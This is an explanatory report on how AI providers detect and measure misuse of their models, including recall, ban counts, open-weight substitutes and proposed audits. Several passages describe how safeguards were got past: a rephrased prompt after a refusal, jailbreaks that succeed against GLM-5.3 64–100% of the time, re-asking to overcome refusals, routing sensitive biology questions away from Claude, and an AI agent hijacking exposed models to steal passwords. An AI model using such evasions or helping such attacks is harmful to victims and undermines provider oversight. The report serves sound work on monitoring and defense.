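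Verification could work for a few narrower activities. Companies that send fake phishing emails to train bank staff have contracts and clients, so a provider could treat them much like security testers. It could also set stricter requirements for anyone who wants to run thousands of artificial personas in private conversations with the public. The operator might have to show the provider the finished app and tell users which profiles are artificial, and the provider could check this by opening an account on the app. GTG-15001 would have found this check harder to pass than one of its business registration, although it did get past Apple's and Google's reviewers.

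## How well detection works

Nobody can calculate a detector's recall, the share of all misuse it catches, without knowing how much it missed. Providers publish what they caught. Suppose a company banned 1,000 malicious accounts in a year. Its recall was 91% if it missed another 100 and 10% if it missed another 9,000, but its report for the year could be the same in either case.

The recall figures that providers do publish come from test sets in which they already know which examples are harmful. There is only indirect evidence of recall on real traffic.

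### What a rise in bans can mean

Leaving aside wrongful bans, the number of malicious accounts a provider bans is roughly

users × share who are malicious × recall

An increase in any of the three raises the number of bans. In this invented example, bans double for three different reasons:

| | Users | Malicious share | Recall | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 200 |
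| Second year, more users | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Second year, more misuse | 10 million | 2 in 10,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Second year, better detection | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 400 |

Bans can double even while misuse becomes rarer. If a provider had 15 million users and one in 15,000 were malicious, it would have 1,000 malicious users. With a recall of 40%, it would detect and ban 400 of them.

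The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how many offenders a provider has stopped. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who produced fake news by rotating through 29 accounts, and Alibaba used thousands of accounts. A provider that closes one large pool of fraudulent accounts may report more bans than a provider that stops hundreds of separate criminals.

### How long operations lasted

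Some of Anthropic's September 2026 cases give an idea of how long misuse can continue:

| Operation | Time it is known to have lasted | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist with stolen API keys | A month | Got into at least 14 organisations |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, using one stolen key | About three weeks | Attacked other organisations, including a French retail chain |
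| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Apparently at least 11 weeks | Published at least 8,913 articles |
| Alibaba's distillation of Claude | May to July 2026 | Exchanged more than 151 million messages and replies |

The figure of 11 weeks is inferred from two dates. The fake news sites published near-identical articles on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards. Anthropic says it stopped this operation early, meaning before the sites had built a real audience. A hacker can do a great deal of damage in much less than 11 weeks, since some of the break-ins in the same report took about three hours.

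Time to detection runs from the first harmful request to the first alert, and none of these figures measures exactly that. Investigators may have left an account open after an alert while they looked for others connected to it. A bigger problem is that the table omits operations nobody caught. If a provider caught half of all operations after two weeks and never caught the other half, its published cases would suggest that detection takes two weeks.

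### Who noticed first

Tips from outsiders prompted two of the nine investigations into influence operations that Anthropic described in September. One tip came from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries, and the other came from OpenAI, after someone it had dealt with before returned to its platform. Anthropic says its own detection or investigations found the other seven. It mostly doesn't say what led it to the hacking cases, so the share that began with outside tips may be different for those.

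Security companies also find misuse by examining malware. The security firm ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Google's Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. Google Threat Intelligence Group then studied the program, found that it could do more than ESET had reported, and disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets. Google may have already been suspicious of the program's requests to Gemini before ESET published, but the public learned of them from ESET.

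In other cases it is unclear whether any provider missed anything. Google believes Gemini was not the model behind the criminals' zero-day exploit in May 2026. If they used another company's model, that company may have missed the misuse, or detected it without disclosing it. If they ran an open-weight model, no provider could have detected it.

### What the safeguards let through

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links to Iran's security forces. Claude had refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. These produced, among other things, a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks.

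In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a police report on suppressing unrest, but after another prompt it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens to target. In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

These failures don't necessarily mean that misuse goes undetected. An investigator can still find the account a week after the model answers a harmful request, and a refusal may lead to no action against the account if nobody checks who sent the request. Outside testers such as Gray Swan and Trajectory Labs measured whether they could get harmful help from Claude, not whether Anthropic would have found and banned them if they had been real criminals, or how soon.

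The Hugging Face incident was an accidental test of that second kind, and OpenAI's systems took 11 days to raise an alert. But OpenAI monitored its customers more closely than its internal tests, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly it catches criminals among its customers.

### What companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most about misuse of their own models. Both describe individual operations in detail, and Anthropic has also published a study of 832 accounts it banned and some of the failures of its safeguards. Anthropic hand-picks the cases it describes, so readers can't learn from them what ordinary misuse looks like.

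Google Threat Intelligence Group combines records from Gemini with its own research and with what Google's incident responders find on victims' computers. It can therefore describe attacks that used other companies' models, which a provider would not see in its own logs. Combining these sources also makes it harder to tell how much of the activity Google caught through Gemini.

Microsoft has contributed mostly as a security company. Its work with OpenAI on state-linked groups and its report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks don't show how often people misuse Microsoft's own AI services. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, so it has no record of what people do with downloaded copies. But it sees scammers on its messaging services, and WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI about the Poipet network. xAI seems to have published little about misuse of its Grok models and isn't a member of the Frontier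 Model Forum.

Among Chinese developers, Z.ai was unusually open about the risks of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it released in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also described systems for screening requests and monitoring the model's work. These disclosures cover the model's abilities and safeguards, but don't mention anyone Z.ai has caught misusing it.

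Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. This accidentally gave Anthropic a rare view of how people use Chinese models. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras to track a single person, and believed the model was Moonshot's Kimi.

A provider that investigates and reports more misuse will appear to have more of it. Many of the best-documented attacks used Claude, but this may only be because Anthropic publishes more cases. If customers or regulators held published cases against a provider, it would have a reason to investigate less.

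### Where blocked users go

Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards, was one of distillation. The obvious explanation is that those safeguards worked, and there is direct evidence for it. Anthropic watched staff at Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) try to extract Fable's hacking skills to train their own models, then give up after the safeguards spoiled their results.

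They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged them less protected. The case is therefore also evidence that misuse moves to other models. A platform that sold scientists covert access to Claude automated this switching. It sent sensitive biology questions to a more permissive model, and its developers wrote a test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude.

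Timing and limited access offer a more mundane explanation for some of the pattern. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. Fable came out only in June, and Mythos was never open to the public. Criminals therefore had far less opportunity to misuse either model than to misuse Opus, and investigators had less time to find any misuse.

Moving a user to a weaker model can still be worthwhile. Anthropic's classifiers confined one researcher, who was planning risky bird flu experiments, to two of its weakest models. The company estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help.

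The benefit of blocking users depends on how many of them find a substitute and how good it is. Suppose 80% of them switch to a model that is 60% as useful to them. As a group, they keep 48% of the help they would have had (0.8 × 0.6), so blocking removes about half. If the substitute improves until it is 90% as useful, they keep 72%. A provider's safeguards can therefore work as well as before but lose much of their value because another model improves.

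### Models that nobody can watch

For many attackers, the best substitute is an open-weight model running on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of such a model permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often train the refusals away.

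Tests suggest that some Chinese models have weak safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, but the other two tests also found weak safeguards in Chinese models.

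There is some evidence that attackers run models on their own machines. The exploit_agent system that Google found in November was connected to locally run models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system uses a locally run model to write its reports on individuals. Banning the consultant stopped the design work, but the surveillance continued.

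Attackers don't need their own hardware. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models other people have left exposed to the internet and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

These examples can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic has the conversation when someone misuses Claude, but when someone misuses GLM-5.3 on their own computer, the evidence stays there unless the police seize the computer or the person makes a mistake. Open-weight models may therefore play a much larger part in crime than the published cases suggest.

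### How far behind they are

Estimates of the gap in hacking ability differ by a few months:

| Source | Open-weight model | Gap behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Several, released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cyber tests. It doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's estimate, because the two used different tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put GLM-5.2, released in June, level with a closed model released in February.

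The measured gap between open-weight and closed models can depend more on the test than on the date. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open-weight models seem to be closest to closed ones on short, well-defined tasks and further behind on long attacks. However, AISI considers its network results the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

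Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. AISI estimates that a long run on its network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for its weaker performance.

### Whether a delay is worth having

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that it is too late to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks criminals could gain most from agents they run privately and direct through every stage of a break-in. On this view, attackers can turn to other models however carefully providers guard their own.

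AISI regards the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Six months is more than four times the 43 days that organisations typically take to fix critical flaws under attack. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If they fix a flaw before a comparable open-weight model arrives, attackers can't use that model to exploit the flaw on updated systems.

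A head start helps less against flaws that come to light later. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen a user's files and saved passwords just by getting them to open a web page. Mozilla can shorten the time between publishing a fix and updating users only by sending updates sooner or publishing the code later.

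*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been more incidents but no catastrophe. Lambert had reasoned that little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3 came out, but a rush of serious flaws followed in October. Lambert still largely holds the original view but is "nervous about it", and points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

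Attackers steal keys, create thousands of accounts and pay resellers to use closed models, even though they could download an open model for free. Presumably the closed models are better or more convenient, which is another reason to doubt that provider detection is pointless. Much of this evidence predates GLM-5.3, though, and attackers' preferences may already be changing.

Detection can also affect how quickly open-weight models improve. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu ran a campaign to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. If providers stop such campaigns, open-weight models may take longer to catch up. Nobody has shown how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from copying, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the copying.

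A few months' delay is valuable against difficult intrusions if defenders use it, but it is worth very little against fraud, because models from 2024 could already match human experts at phishing emails. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. A scammer who is banned from ChatGPT can translate romance-scam messages with a model on a laptop, so the ban is mainly an inconvenience.

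### What would measure it

The most direct way to estimate recall is to plant misuse and see how much of it the provider finds. An outside organisation could open 200 accounts and use them for realistic operations against practice systems and invented victims, without telling the provider's investigators which accounts to look for. If the provider caught 150, its recall on this kind of misuse would be about 75%, give or take 6 percentage points. The testers would also know when each operation began, so they could measure how long the provider took to detect it.

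The result would also help to estimate real misuse. A provider with 75% recall that had caught 300 real operations could infer a total of about 400. But if real attackers hid better than the testers, the true number would be higher. The planted accounts would have to include hard cases, such as work split between several accounts or sent through a consenting customer's API key. They would also have to be rare, because investigators who expect one account in ten to be a test will behave differently from those who expect one in 100,000.

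Outside auditors could instead look for misuse among accounts that the provider hadn't flagged. A random search would be slow, because if one unflagged account in 10,000 is malicious, an auditor would have to review about 10,000 to find one. Auditors could concentrate on accounts that came close to being flagged, as long as they also sampled some of the others and adjusted their estimate of missed misuse for the different sampling rates. They would be reading innocent people's conversations, so they would need strict rules on what they could keep.

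Comparing companies would also require common definitions. Providers could count operations separately from accounts and report four dates for each operation: the first known misuse, the first alert, the ban and any return. Some operators, like the one behind the covert platform for scientists, return within days, so reporting only the ban would make the outcome look much better than it was.

Finally, investigators could estimate recall by comparing victims' records with providers' logs. Suppose they find 50 break-ins in which the attackers left evidence of using a particular provider's model, and the provider had already flagged 20 of them. That would suggest a recall of 40%. The estimate would probably be too high, since careless attackers are easier for both victims and providers to catch. Investigators would also need to know which provider's logs to check, and nobody has publicly named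 the model used in 170 of the 289 attacks listed by *AI Hacking Incidents*.
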